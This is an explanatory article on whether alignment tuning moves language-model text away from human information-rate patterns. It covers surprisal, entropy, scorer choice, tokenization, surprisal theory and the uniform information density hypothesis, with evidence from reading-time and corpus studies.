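# Does alignment tuning move language model text away from human information-rate patterns?

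## What is an information profile, and what is being compared?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers usually build one in two stages. They first train it to predict a very large collection of text, most of it written by people. They then train it further to follow instructions, give answers that people rate highly, or solve problems with checkable answers. ChatGPT and Claude went through both stages. The second stage, called "alignment tuning" or "post-training" among other names, changes how a model writes.

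In human writing, some words are easy to guess from the words before them and others are not, and people mix the two in measurable and partly regular ways. A language model learns many of these patterns from its training text during pretraining. Whether alignment tuning then moves its output away from them is an empirical question, and it is easy to get wrong because several different measurements have similar names.

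### Surprisal, entropy and log loss

Language models work on tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token and a rarer word several. At every position the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that came next:

$$s(x_t) = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

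Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. Surprisal is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so the surprisal of the whole text is the sum of its tokens' surprisals.

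Entropy belongs to a position rather than to a token. It is the average surprisal of all the candidates for the next place, weighted by their probabilities:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

Eight equally likely candidates for the next token give an entropy of 3 bits. If one candidate has 99 percent of the probability and another has the rest, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. If the unlikely candidate occurs, it has a surprisal of 6.6 bits, even though the entropy at that position was almost zero. The entropy rate is the average entropy per token over a text or over many sampled texts.

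Log loss is the mean surprisal that a model assigns to text by someone else, here usually people. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, write entropy and log loss in a way that shows how close they are:

$$H(p) = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p}\,(-\log p(Y)), \qquad L(p) = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \text{human}}\,(-\log p(Y))$$

The quantity inside the brackets is the same on both sides, but the text $Y$ comes from the model on the left and from human writers on the right. Perplexity is the exponential of log loss, so a log loss of 4 bits is a perplexity of 16. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that a perplexity of $k$ amounts to a choice among $k$ equally likely options.

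Log loss has two parts. One is the entropy of human text, the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect predictor. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Nobody can observe the entropy directly, but the divergence is never negative, so researchers use the log loss of a good model as an upper bound on the entropy.

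### Level and shape

A text's information profile is the sequence of its tokens' surprisals. It has a level, which is the mean, and a shape, which is how the values vary around the mean. For example, suppose the four tokens of text A have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2, and the four tokens of text B have probabilities 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Each text has a total probability of 1/128, or 7 bits, and a mean of 1.75 bits per token. The two texts therefore have the same entropy rate and perplexity, even though their profiles have different shapes.

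Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis*, compare several ways to put a number on unevenness. One is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean $\mu$. Another is the average squared step from each token to the next:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(s_n - \mu)^2, \qquad \text{step} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N}(s_n - s_{n-1})^2$$

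| | Surprisals (bits) | Mean | Variance | Squared step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 1, 2, 3, 1 | 1.75 | 0.6875 | 2.00 |
| Text B | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 1.75 | 0.1875 | 0.33 |
| Text A's values in rising order | 1, 1, 2, 3 | 1.75 | 0.6875 | 0.67 |

The last row shows that the two measures can disagree. Sorting text A's values cuts the step measure to a third but leaves the variance unchanged, because variance ignores order. A text whose values rise gradually can therefore have the same variance as one whose values jump about. In addition, $\mu$ can be the mean of the sentence, the document or the whole language, and a text can be even by one of these standards and uneven by another.

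### What tuning does to a base model

A base model has been through only the first stage of training, which adjusts its parameters solely to lower its log loss on a fixed text collection. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) describe two consequences in *From Simulation to Enaction*. The model has to spread its probability over many continuations, because most texts have many plausible ones. It also never receives its own output as input during this stage, so training does not push it to account for the effects of what it writes. A base model's probabilities are therefore estimates of how often people write each continuation.

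Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, keeps the log loss objective but changes the training text. Developers continue training the model on example conversations in which an assistant answers requests well, and they typically train only on the assistant's turns. The model still learns to imitate text, but from a much narrower range of writing.

Preference training optimises for answers that people prefer, rather than for imitating human text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained towards answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model's probabilities directly from the pairs, without a second model. With either method, a phrasing that people rarely write can end up with most of the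 probability because raters slightly preferred it to the alternatives.

Training with verifiable rewards replaces the rater with an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether code passes its tests. The check does not measure how easily a reader can follow the text. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, point out that such training therefore rewards a correct answer and not necessarily a clear one.

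Commercial assistants have typically been through some mixture of these training stages, so it is hard to tell which stage caused a given change. Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, helps separate the effects because its developers published the 32-billion-parameter model after each stage: base, instruction tuning, DPO and verifiable rewards.

### Who wrote the text, and which model scores it

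The scorer is the model whose probabilities go into the surprisal formula. It may or may not be the model that wrote the text, so "the surprisal of model text" can refer to measurements used to answer different questions.

A researcher can have a model score human text. Cao and colleagues gave models 128 tokens from a Wikipedia passage, a story from an online writing forum or a solution to a programming contest, and computed log loss on the rest of the human original. Doing this for a base model and its tuned version shows whether tuning made human text harder for the model to predict. It doesn't show the information profile of the tuned model's own writing, because a model might predict human text badly and still write prose with a human profile, or the reverse.

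A model can also score its own text, which estimates its entropy rate, or how much choice it leaves open as it writes. These scores are hard to compare across models because each model uses its own probabilities. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026), which uses perplexity of this kind, warns that the values are specific to each model and should be read against that model's own baseline. Text with a low score is predictable to the model that wrote it but may be quite unpredictable to other models or to people.

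A language model's entropy can be much lower on its own text than on other text. Asvin G. and Lindsey computed the entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a tuned model from Meta, at every token of its own chat replies and found a median of 0.02 nats. On ordinary web pages without chat formatting, the median was 1.74 nats. This is roughly the difference between having one possible next token and having six equally likely ones.

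Part of the explanation is that a model sampling from its own distribution picks each token as often as its probabilities dictate, so the expected surprisal of its output equals its entropy. The expected surprisal of human text is the entropy of human text plus a divergence term, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the human one. A model's own text can still have higher surprisal than careful human prose if the model's predictions are very flat. Cao and colleagues found that with unmodified sampling, base models' entropy per token rose as the output grew longer and ended up above their log loss on human text. (A model is entropy-calibrated when the two are equal.) Tuned models usually have much more concentrated predictions, so their samples contain mostly high-probability tokens, while human writing often includes tokens to which they assigned little probability.

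The chat-versus-web comparison also changes the author, the kind of text and whether it is in chat format, all at once. To isolate authorship, Asvin G. and Lindsey had five tuned models answer the same 20 prompts, then computed each model's entropy on all the models' answers, always in the assistant's format. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, but the difference was only 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models of around 70 billion parameters and disappeared at around 2 billion. So most of the drop from 1.74 to 0.02 probably comes from the chat format and the kind of text, and a smaller part from authorship.

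The remaining option is to apply one fixed scorer to both human and model text. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, to score personal narratives and three assistants' rewrites of them. The originals had a perplexity of 22.8, compared with 17.7 for the rewrites by GPT-5.4, 20.7 for those by Claude Sonnet and 21.8 for those by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The drop for GPT-5.4 is a little over a third of a bit per token. Because GPT-2 wrote none of these texts, the lower perplexities cannot result from a model scoring its own output.

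Of the three, this is the closest to what people usually mean when they ask whether model text is "more predictable", but the result still depends on the scorer. Clark and colleagues counted word sequences against collections of human text and found the opposite result, with nine recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, using more rare word combinations than human writers did in comparable genres. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they used different models and different kinds of text. But even for the same two texts, a scorer that uses only adjacent words and one that uses hundreds of words of context can easily rank them in opposite orders.

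A fixed scorer usually lacks the prompt as well. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wang, Rushing and colleagues, 2026) describes this mismatch in machine-text detection. The writing model samples from $p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)$, where $c$ is the instruction, and the scorer computes $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$. If a user asks for a description of haggis and the reply begins with "Haggis", that word was close to certain for the model that wrote it. A scorer without the request gives the word a very low probability, so the reply's measured information includes information that was already in the question. Human texts have missing context too, such as an essay assignment or a headline, so a fair comparison has to supply context for both sides or withhold it from both.

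The choice of scorer can also bias the comparison. The experiment with the five models showed that a tuned scorer has lower entropy on text it generated itself. When Asvin G. and Lindsey scored the same answers with the base version of Llama, the tuned version's answers no longer had unusually low entropy. This is a reason to prefer base models as scorers.

### Settings, access and units

Sampling settings change entropy even without tuning. The main setting is temperature, which sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before it draws a token by raising each one to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. If four candidate tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy at temperature 1 is 1.75 bits. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.73, 0.18, 0.05 and 0.05, and the entropy falls to 1.19 bits. Cao and colleagues lowered the temperature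 from 0.95 to 0.8 on real models and found that entropy fell and log loss on human text rose, as they also found for instruction tuning. A study that compares a base model at temperature 1 with an assistant at 0.7 therefore cannot separate the effect of tuning from that of temperature. Methods that discard the least likely tokens before sampling raise the same problem.

Access is a harder constraint. The companies behind the most widely used assistants do not release the base versions, and they show outsiders the probabilities of a few top tokens at most. Outsiders would need the full probabilities to compute a model's entropy or its log loss on human text, and the base version to measure how much difference tuning made. They can only collect the output and score it with another model. Of the fourteen models in the study by Clark and colleagues, seven were Claude or GPT models, and only two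 small families, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B, included a base version for comparison. Controlled evidence on tuning therefore comes almost entirely from open models, many of them much less capable than the leading ones.

The choice of unit also matters, because language models process text as tokens, which often don't line up with the words people read. In *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026) argue that the surprisal of "the next unit" has no definite value until the units are defined. Their example is "don't", which GPT-2 splits into "don" and "'t", a standard linguistic scheme splits into "do" and "n't", and a rule that splits at spaces leaves whole.

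Both the level and the shape of a profile depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose two models each assign a rare surname 12 bits in total. If the first treats the name as a single token, its profile has one spike of 12 bits. If the second splits it into three tokens, their surprisals might be 10, 1.5 and 0.5 bits, because the rest of the name is easy to guess once it has begun. The mean per token is then 4 bits instead of 12, and the profile has a steep drop that reflects the tokenizer more than the writing. A base model and its tuned version normally share a tokenizer, so this problem doesn't usually affect comparisons within a family. To compare models across families, researchers need a common unit such as the word or the character. The standard method is to add up the token surprisals within each word, though Kiegeland and colleagues note that this sum leaves out the probability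 that the word ends where it does.

The choice of unit also affects results in reading data. Kiegeland and colleagues used eye movements from 46 people reading 12 short encyclopedia excerpts and recomputed GPT-2's surprisal for different units. Surprisal improved predictions of how long readers looked at each word-like unit, but it made no significant difference for single characters.

### From surprisal to the reader

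What connects these numbers to psychology is surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008. It holds that the effort of processing a word rises in proportion to its surprisal:

$$\text{effort}(w_t) \propto -\log p_{\text{human}}(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

Levy's rationale was that a word's surprisal equals how much the word changes a reader's beliefs about the structure of the sentence. Because surprisal is logarithmic, the difference between probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.0099 should matter as much as the difference between 0.01 and 0.99 (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2026, *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*). Experiments in which volunteers guess the next word cannot measure probabilities as small as 0.0001, so psychologists use language models' predictions in place of people's.

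If effort is strictly proportional to information, texts A and B above take equal effort because each carries 7 bits, and the shape of the profile doesn't matter. Claiming that shape matters requires a further hypothesis, uniform information density, under which people prefer information to be spread evenly.

Broad evidence links surprisal to reading time. According to *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026), earlier studies found that model surprisal predicts reading times in eleven languages, and that reading time rises linearly with surprisal across more than 2.2 million data points in English. The best-known failure concerns sentences like "The horse raced past the barn fell", where readers take "raced" for the main verb and have to start again. Models predict only a tenth to a thirtieth of the slowdown. The fault might lie in the theory or in the models' probabilities. Yoshida and colleagues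 trained versions of GPT-2 on reading times for such sentences, and the models then predicted the right slowdowns on new ones, so these slowdowns are compatible with the theory. Yoshida and colleagues also reasonably ask what evidence could then count against it.

Language models that predict text better can be worse at predicting how long people take to read it. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, computed surprisal with 17 models from three families, ranging from about 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They tested how much each model's surprisal improved a statistical model of reading times that already included factors such as word length. The data came from 181 people reading stories one word at a time and 10 people reading newspaper editorials under an eye tracker. In each family, the smallest model improved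 the fit most, and the fit got steadily worse with size. Large models assigned nouns, adjectives and especially names surprisals too low to account for the time readers spent on them. Oh and Schuler attribute this to memory, because the models were trained on far more text than any person has read and can complete sequences that are new to a human reader.

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer another explanation, in which reading times follow simple statistics, chiefly how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. As a model trains, its predictions first come to resemble those statistics and then move beyond them. In the models they examined, the fit to eye-tracking data was usually best when the resemblance was closest. Under either explanation, the scorer with the lowest log loss gives the tightest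 estimate of how predictable human text is but a poor estimate of how predictable it feels to readers. Tuning seems to worsen this problem, since *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (2023) found that surprisal from instruction-tuned models often fits reading times less well than surprisal from base models.

In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) object to treating such fits as explanations. They distinguish Surprisal Theory, a claim about what makes processing hard, from lower-case surprisal, a number computed from a particular model. In one test, they found that the next-word probabilities of GPT-2 and Pythia, two models of similar size, correlated at 0.92, although the models built up those probabilities very differently across their internal layers. They argue that agreement in output is weak evidence that either process resembles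 a human one.

The most awkward evidence they cite is an error in the Natural Stories Corpus, a very widely used set of reading times. In 2025 its maintainers announced that the original release had misaligned the times by one word. Surprisal had successfully predicted the misaligned times for years. If a measure of effort at a given word predicts reading times about as well at the neighbouring word, its success is weaker evidence about processing than it seemed. Oh and Schuler's one-word-at-a-time data came from this corpus, although they found the same trend in the separate eye-tracking data.

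Buxó-Lugo and colleagues' argument concerns theories of the mind, and comparing human and model text doesn't require such a theory. The comparison needs only a stated scorer, a stated unit and the same treatment for both texts. Their argument does mean, however, that a lower average surprisal is not enough to conclude that a text is easier to read.

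## How do people spread information across speech and text?

Conversation happens in real time, and a listener can take in only so much at once. Most theories of how people spread information start from that limit and borrow their argument from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication over noisy channels such as telephone lines. A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry information with few errors. A sender who exceeds the capacity loses part of the message, and one who stays far below it wastes time. If the capacity doesn't change, it is best to send information at a steady rate just under it.

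Giulianelli and Fernández (2021), in *Analysing Human Strategies of Information Transmission as a Function of Discourse Context*, describe the same trade-off in terms of the speaker's and listener's effort. A short, dense utterance saves the speaker effort, but the listener has to fill in more from context and may get it wrong. A long, redundant utterance reduces that risk but takes the speaker more effort.

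In speech, the rate is information per second, so speakers can adjust it without changing their words. In 2004, Matthew Aylett and Alice Turk proposed that speakers shorten predictable syllables and lengthen unpredictable ones, which evens out the rate. Juzek (2024), in *Signal Smoothing and Syntactic Choices*, accepts this part of the theory but doubts much of the rest. Juzek also cites Coupé and colleagues' 2019 finding that languages convey about the same amount of information per second.

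These results don't carry over directly to text. A speaker can convey information at a constant rate per second even when surprisal varies widely from word to word, as long as the surprising words take longer to say. Text has no durations, and researchers measure the information in language models' output per token or per word. The human baseline therefore has to come from studies of words and sentences, where the evidence for an even rate is weaker.

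### Does the rate stay level through a document?

In 2002 Dmitriy Genzel and Eugene Charniak proposed that the tenth sentence of a document carries as much information per word as the first, given everything the reader has already read. They called this entropy rate constancy. They couldn't measure it directly, because they had only n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it and ignore the rest of the document. They relied instead on an indirect argument, which Verma, Tomlin and Klein (2023), in *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, set out in formulas. Let $L_i$ be the last few words before the word $X_i$, and let $C_i$ be the rest of the document so far. Then:

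$$H(X_i \mid C_i, L_i) = H(X_i \mid L_i) - I(X_i; C_i \mid L_i)$$

The left side is the uncertainty about the word given everything before it, which is constant under the hypothesis. $H(X_i \mid L_i)$ is the uncertainty given only the last few words, and an n-gram model can estimate it. The last term is the mutual information, or how much the wider context reduces that uncertainty. Genzel and Charniak reasoned that the wider context reduces uncertainty more as a document goes on, so if the left side is constant, the n-gram estimate has to rise. They found that it did in *Wall Street Journal* articles.

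A constant information rate would make the n-gram estimate rise, but so would other patterns, so the rise doesn't establish that the rate is constant. Suppose the estimate goes from 9 bits in the first sentence to 9.5 bits in the twentieth. If the wider context lowers uncertainty by half a bit by then, the true rate has stayed level. If it lowers uncertainty by a bit and a half, the true rate has fallen by one bit.

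Verma and colleagues used GPT-2, which can use hundreds of words of context, to measure how surprising each word is given the text before it. They looked at the first 500 tokens of articles from the *New York Times*, an Arabic newspaper, and a set of web news written after GPT-2's training. With an n-gram model, surprisal rose over the course of the articles in all three collections, as in the 2002 study. With GPT-2, it fell steeply over the opening words, then kept declining slowly in the *Times*, rose and levelled off in the web news, and rose slowly before falling again in the Arabic paper. They found no clear support for a constant information rate.

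Part of the opening drop in surprisal occurs because the scorer must first infer what kind of text it is processing. When Verma and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the same kind of news, surprisal fell most at the beginnings of articles. Supplying the headline also made the first words much easier to predict but had little effect after 100 words. Leaving out a prompt or headline will therefore distort surprisal estimates more at the opening of a text than in the rest.

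Verma and colleagues don't think their result refutes the even-rate theory. GPT-2 has exact access to everything in its context window, whereas people forget much of what they have read. The end of an article may therefore be less predictable to a reader than to GPT-2, so the information rate could still be even for readers.

For newspaper text, Giulianelli and Fernández got a result closer to the original hypothesis. They used GPT-2 to compute the average surprisal of sentences in context and found no significant change with sentence position in *Wall Street Journal* articles. Verma and colleagues found an initial drop in the same collection, but they plotted single words, and averaging over sentences probably hides most of that drop.

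In spoken British conversation, by contrast, information per word fell by about 2 percent with each doubling of the utterance's position, or roughly 11 percent by the 64th utterance. In written chats between people playing a picture-matching game, it fell by about 1 percent per doubling. The players kept describing the same pictures, so the context soon made their words easier to predict. Giulianelli and Fernández suggest that in open conversation, speakers' social aims may outweigh efficiency.

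If people avoid sharp changes in surprisal from one sentence to the next, neighbouring sentences should be more alike than they would be in a random order. They were not in any of the three collections, even though the newspaper articles stayed close to an overall average surprisal.

### The optional "that"

The best-known form of the uniform information density (UID) hypothesis, due to Roger Levy and Florian Jaeger, is that speakers who can put the same message in several ways tend to prefer the ones that spread information more evenly. The standard test case is the English word "that", which a speaker can include or leave out in "The boss complained (that) they were crazy."

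UID predicts that people use "that" more often where a clause is less expected. Suppose a clause follows "complained" one time in eight, which carries 3 bits, and one such clause in four begins with "they", which carries 2 bits. Without "that", the word "they" carries all 5 bits, because it signals both that a clause has begun and how it begins. With "that", 3 bits fall on "that" and 2 on "they", ignoring the information in the choice to say "that" at all. If a clause follows "think" half the time, "they" carries only 3 bits on its own, and adding "that" would insert a word that carries 1 bit.

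Jaeger reported in 2010 that speakers used "that" more often before less predictable clauses, based on several thousand clauses from recorded American conversations. Jaeger measured predictability by how often each verb takes a clause. Hao and Kaiser (2025), in *Uniform Information Density and Syntactic Reduction*, repeated the study on 51,276 clauses from video calls between strangers and found the same pattern.

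Hao and Kaiser then tested whether the effect came from predictability or from particular verbs. Jaeger's measure gives every instance of "think" the same value, so any habit speakers have with "think" can look like an effect of predictability. When they allowed each verb its own baseline rate of "that", the estimated effect of this measure halved and was no longer statistically significant. They had also trained a small neural network to estimate the chance of a clause from GPT-2's internal representation of the verb in context. This estimate can vary between instances of "think", and its effect remained under the same control. A clause one standard deviation less predictable raised the odds of "that" by about 13 percent.

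Information density therefore seems to have a modest effect of its own. Speakers also used "that" more often if the previous such clause had included it, and less often after the subject "I" or when the next word was "that". Jaeger had controlled for verbs and still found the effect, but Hao and Kaiser suspect that the smaller sample exaggerated it.

The pattern also appears in writing. Rabinovich (2024), in *That's Optional*, collected nearly 100,000 sentences from Reddit. Writers included "that" more often when the clause's first word had high surprisal, and also when the entropy at that point was high. Using these and other factors, including sentence length and verb frequency, a statistical model classified 63 percent of the sentences correctly, compared with 59 percent for always guessing that the writer had left "that" out. The effect is clear in a large sample, but it doesn't help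 much in predicting whether any one sentence will include "that".

A rival account, based on word availability, is that speakers say whatever is ready and add "that" to gain time when the next word is slow to come. Unexpected words tend to come slowly, so this account and UID often make the same prediction. They make different predictions about Mandarin classifiers, the short words that speakers put before a counted noun. Speakers can often choose between a general classifier and one specific to that kind of noun. The specific one gives the listener advance information about the noun, so UID predicts more use of it before unpredictable nouns. But a speaker needs to have the noun in mind to choose it, so the availability account predicts more use of the general one. Hao and Kaiser, who regard the two accounts as compatible, cite a 2018 study by Zhan and Levy in which availability explained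 the choices better. Hao and Kaiser's own data fit both accounts, since speakers also used "that" more with infrequent verbs and before infrequent subjects.

The difference matters for language models because they don't take longer to retrieve some words than others, as people do. To the extent that people's choices depend on how quickly words come to mind, a base model would reproduce the pattern only because its training text contains it.

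### When does an even spread save effort?

Because surprisal theory makes effort proportional to information, UID needs a different relationship if it is to follow from readers' effort. Meister and colleagues give a formula for the effort of a whole utterance $u$ of $N$ words:

$$\text{effort}(u) \propto \sum_{n=1}^{N} s(u_n)^k + c \cdot N$$

Here $s(u_n)$ is the surprisal of the $n$th word, $c$ is a fixed amount of effort for every word, and the exponent $k$ determines how fast effort grows with surprisal. Texts A and B from the previous section have surprisals of 1, 2, 3, 1 and 2, 2, 2, 1 bits, and which one takes more effort depends on $k$. The table gives only the first term of the formula, since the texts have the same length and the second term is therefore the same for both.

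| | $k = 1/2$ | $k = 1$ | $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 5.15 | 7 | 15 |
| Text B (more even) | 5.24 | 7 | 13 |
| Perfectly even (1.75 bits each) | 5.29 | 7 | 12.25 |

With $k = 2$, moving one bit from a peak to a trough reduces effort at the peak more than it adds effort at the trough, so the even text is the easiest. With $k = 1$, the two changes cancel out. With $k$ below 1, the uneven text is easier.

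The fixed cost $c$ also has a job to do. With $k$ above 1 and no fixed cost, a speaker could keep reducing effort by spreading the message over more and more words. The fixed cost stops this and produces a best rate per word, which follows from minimising the formula for a message of a given size:

$$s^* = \left(\frac{c}{k-1}\right)^{1/k}$$

For example, $k = 2$ and $c = 4$ give 2 bits per word, regardless of the message. An exponent $k$ above 1 would therefore explain both an even spread of information and a common target rate.

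Meister and colleagues looked for such an exponent in English reading times and in people's judgements of whether sentences are acceptable. The reading times were consistent with $k = 1$ and also with a value slightly above it. The judgements were clearer, and people found sentences with less even information less acceptable. The average rate of the whole language worked better as the target for an even rate than the average of the sentence or document, as expected if channel capacity is fixed. But Juzek points out that the unacceptable sentences included ungrammatical ones from the linguistics literature, which speakers wouldn't normally consider using. An ungrammatical word is likely to produce a spike in surprisal, so the result is weaker evidence about preferences among normal sentences.

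Four of the same researchers then took part in a much larger test. In *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) analysed the 2.2 million English data points mentioned in the previous section, which come from six datasets. They computed surprisal with five language models, from simple word counts to GPT-3, and used a statistical method that could fit a curve of almost any shape. They also fitted versions with the exponent on surprisal fixed at 1/2, 3/4, 1, 4/3 or 2, and tested each on held-back data. The unrestricted curve did no better than an exponent of 1, which did best overall of the fixed values. An exponent of 1 means that effort is linear in surprisal, or equivalently logarithmic in probability.

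The exceptions were reading times from the Natural Stories Corpus and surprisals from GPT-J, a model with several billion parameters, which were best fit by an exponent of 4/3, and surprisals from GPT-3, which were best fit by an exponent of 2. Shain and colleagues give the GPT-J and GPT-3 results less weight because both models predicted reading times worse than the small GPT-2 did. The test passages may also have been in GPT-3's training data, which would make its surprisals for difficult words too low and the curve artificially steep.

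The larger study is the better evidence on reading, and it removes the simplest explanation for UID, because at $k = 1$ an even text is no quicker to read than an uneven one with the same total information. Speakers might still prefer an even spread because it helps them plan or prevents misunderstandings, neither of which reading times measure well. The finding is also relevant to training, because some researchers have built evenness into language models' training objectives, as Giulianelli and Fernández note.

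### Rises and falls inside a document

In human text, information varies widely from word to word, and part of the variation is regular. Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2025), in *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours*, studied texts in English, Spanish, German, Dutch, Basque and Brazilian Portuguese. Linguists had already divided these texts into elementary discourse units, the smallest spans that make a point of their own, often a single clause. Surprisal was low just before the end of a unit and jumped at the start of the next. In German, the last token of a sentence had a mean surprisal of 1.07 and the first token of the next sentence 7.06. Part of this gap arises because the last token is usually a full stop, which is easy to predict. But surprisal rose nearly as much, from 1.30 to 6.39, at the boundaries of discourse units, many of which fall inside sentences.

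Tsipidi and colleagues also tested whether surprisal rises and falls in regular waves. They fitted sine and cosine curves, scaled so that one full cycle spanned a discourse unit, sentence, paragraph or document. Their baseline model already accounted for each token's distance from a boundary, so the curves could improve on it only by capturing more than the jumps at boundaries. Curves scaled to discourse units reduced the squared prediction error by about 4 to 9 percent, depending on the language, and fit best in every language except Spanish. The waves are real but small, and most of the variation between tokens remains unexplained.

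One possible reason surprisal peaks at the start of a unit is that new units often introduce new people, things or topics, which earlier text does little to predict. Tsipidi and colleagues also suggest that capacity itself may vary. Studies of reading find that processing effort builds up towards the end of a phrase, where readers have to put its parts together. If less capacity is available there, an efficient speaker would convey information more slowly before a boundary and faster after it. This would preserve the noisy-channel argument but weaken it, because almost any profile is efficient if capacity is free to vary with it.

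The peaks also depend on how much context the scoring model is given. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) compared surprisals for image captions in 30 languages, computed with and without the image. With the image, surprisal varied less within a caption in every language except Telugu. For illustrated stories in 13 languages, the image reduced the variance somewhat, the preceding text reduced it more, and the two together reduced it most. Context lowered surprisal most at the beginnings of sentences and paragraphs, where the peaks are. Some of the unevenness measured in human text therefore arises because the scoring model lacks context that the writer and reader had.

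But variance can also fall simply because the average does. For the caption "A polar bear is swimming", the study reports these surprisals:

| | A | polar | bear | is | swimming | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 10.34 | 7.87 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 2.95 | 4.44 | 4.46 |
| With the image | 10.45 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 1.43 | 0.39 | 2.55 | 4.44 |

The image makes "polar" easy to guess and leaves a single peak in surprisal at the start. The standard deviation hardly changes, but its ratio to the mean rises from 1.01 to 1.74. Across all the captions, this ratio rose when the scorer had the image, even though the variance fell. In the stories, the ratio usually fell or stayed the same. Comparing any two kinds of text with different average surprisals raises the same problem, because one can be more even by variance but not by this ratio.

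### How strong is the preference?

Juzek's first objection to UID is that uniformity is not clearly defined. A sentence that climbs steadily from very low to very high surprisal counts as uniform if we measure the change from word to word. A sentence whose surprisal stays exhaustingly high throughout counts as uniform if we measure distance from the sentence's own mean, but not if we measure distance from the mean of the whole language. Jaeger's wording, that speakers prefer the variant with more uniform density, does not settle which measure is right.

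Juzek also points to constructions that people use regularly although they spread information less evenly. German speakers normally put the verb last after *weil* ("because") but sometimes put it second. In a collection of German chat messages, 24 of 469 uses of *weil* had the verb second, and the normal order would have spread information more evenly in 17 of those. The writers may have wanted to sound informal, which surprisal doesn't measure.

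Published studies that support uniform information density (UID) outnumber those with mixed or negative results by more than three to one. *The Role of UID for the Usage of Verb Phrase Ellipsis* lists support from dropped case markers in Japanese, dropped subjects in Russian and dropped articles in German newspapers. Juzek cites negative results for word order in Hindi and English and a mixed result for German articles. Juzek also notes that journals are less likely to publish negative results, so the true ratio is probably less favourable. Many of the positive results concern small, optional elements, while several of the negative ones concern the order of whole phrases.

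Juzek collected 936 English sentences covering nine constructions, wrote the alternative version of each, and tested whether a measure of evenness could identify the sentence a person had produced. The surprisals came mainly from a version of GPT-3.5, itself a tuned model, though GPT-2 gave similar results. In one pair, a person had produced "It is tough to score" and Juzek had constructed "To score is tough". The real sentence has surprisals of 5.33, 1.93, 7.47, 0.30 and 8.14 bits, and the constructed one has 6.76, 9.48, 6.45 and 9.72. The constructed sentence is more even by both the word-to-word measure and the distance from its own mean, so neither measure identified the real one.

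Across all pairs, these two measures were right 53 and 52 percent of the time, and distance from the language-wide mean was right 45 percent. Always choosing the more frequent construction would have scored 55 percent. Choosing the sentence with the lower average surprisal did best, at 64 percent, but this is nearly circular, since a construction has low surprisal largely because people use it often.

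Juzek's test is stricter than the hypothesis requires. Under UID, people prefer the more even version when other things are equal, but the test did not account for emphasis, rhythm or the difficulty of keeping distant words in mind. A weak preference could exist and still fail to predict most choices. The result does count against the idea that evenness strongly shapes sentence structure in general. Juzek proposes that UID's successes with "that" are really about sound, since adding a short word works like lengthening a syllable. Rabinovich's Reddit data are harder to explain this way because writers show the pattern too, although informal online writing may carry over habits from speech.

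### How much do genres differ?

The information rate of human text differs widely between kinds of writing. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token for 925 human-written stories from Reddit, scored with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. At three to four characters per token, this is close to Shannon's estimate of about 1 bit per character. Rates were lower for children's stories and higher for modern poetry. Individual stories varied widely when they were short and much less when they were long, so a short text can be far from its genre's average without being unusual.

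Zhong and colleagues connect these differences to how texts are organised. They had language models divide each text into a few coherent parts, then keep dividing those parts down to single words. A random model of this process fitted human-written children's stories best when each division had at most three parts. The best maximum was four for fiction and six for poetry. The model's entropy for each genre came close to the measured rate. The researchers suggest that the number of parts may reflect how much a reader has to keep in mind at once, but they did not test this on readers.

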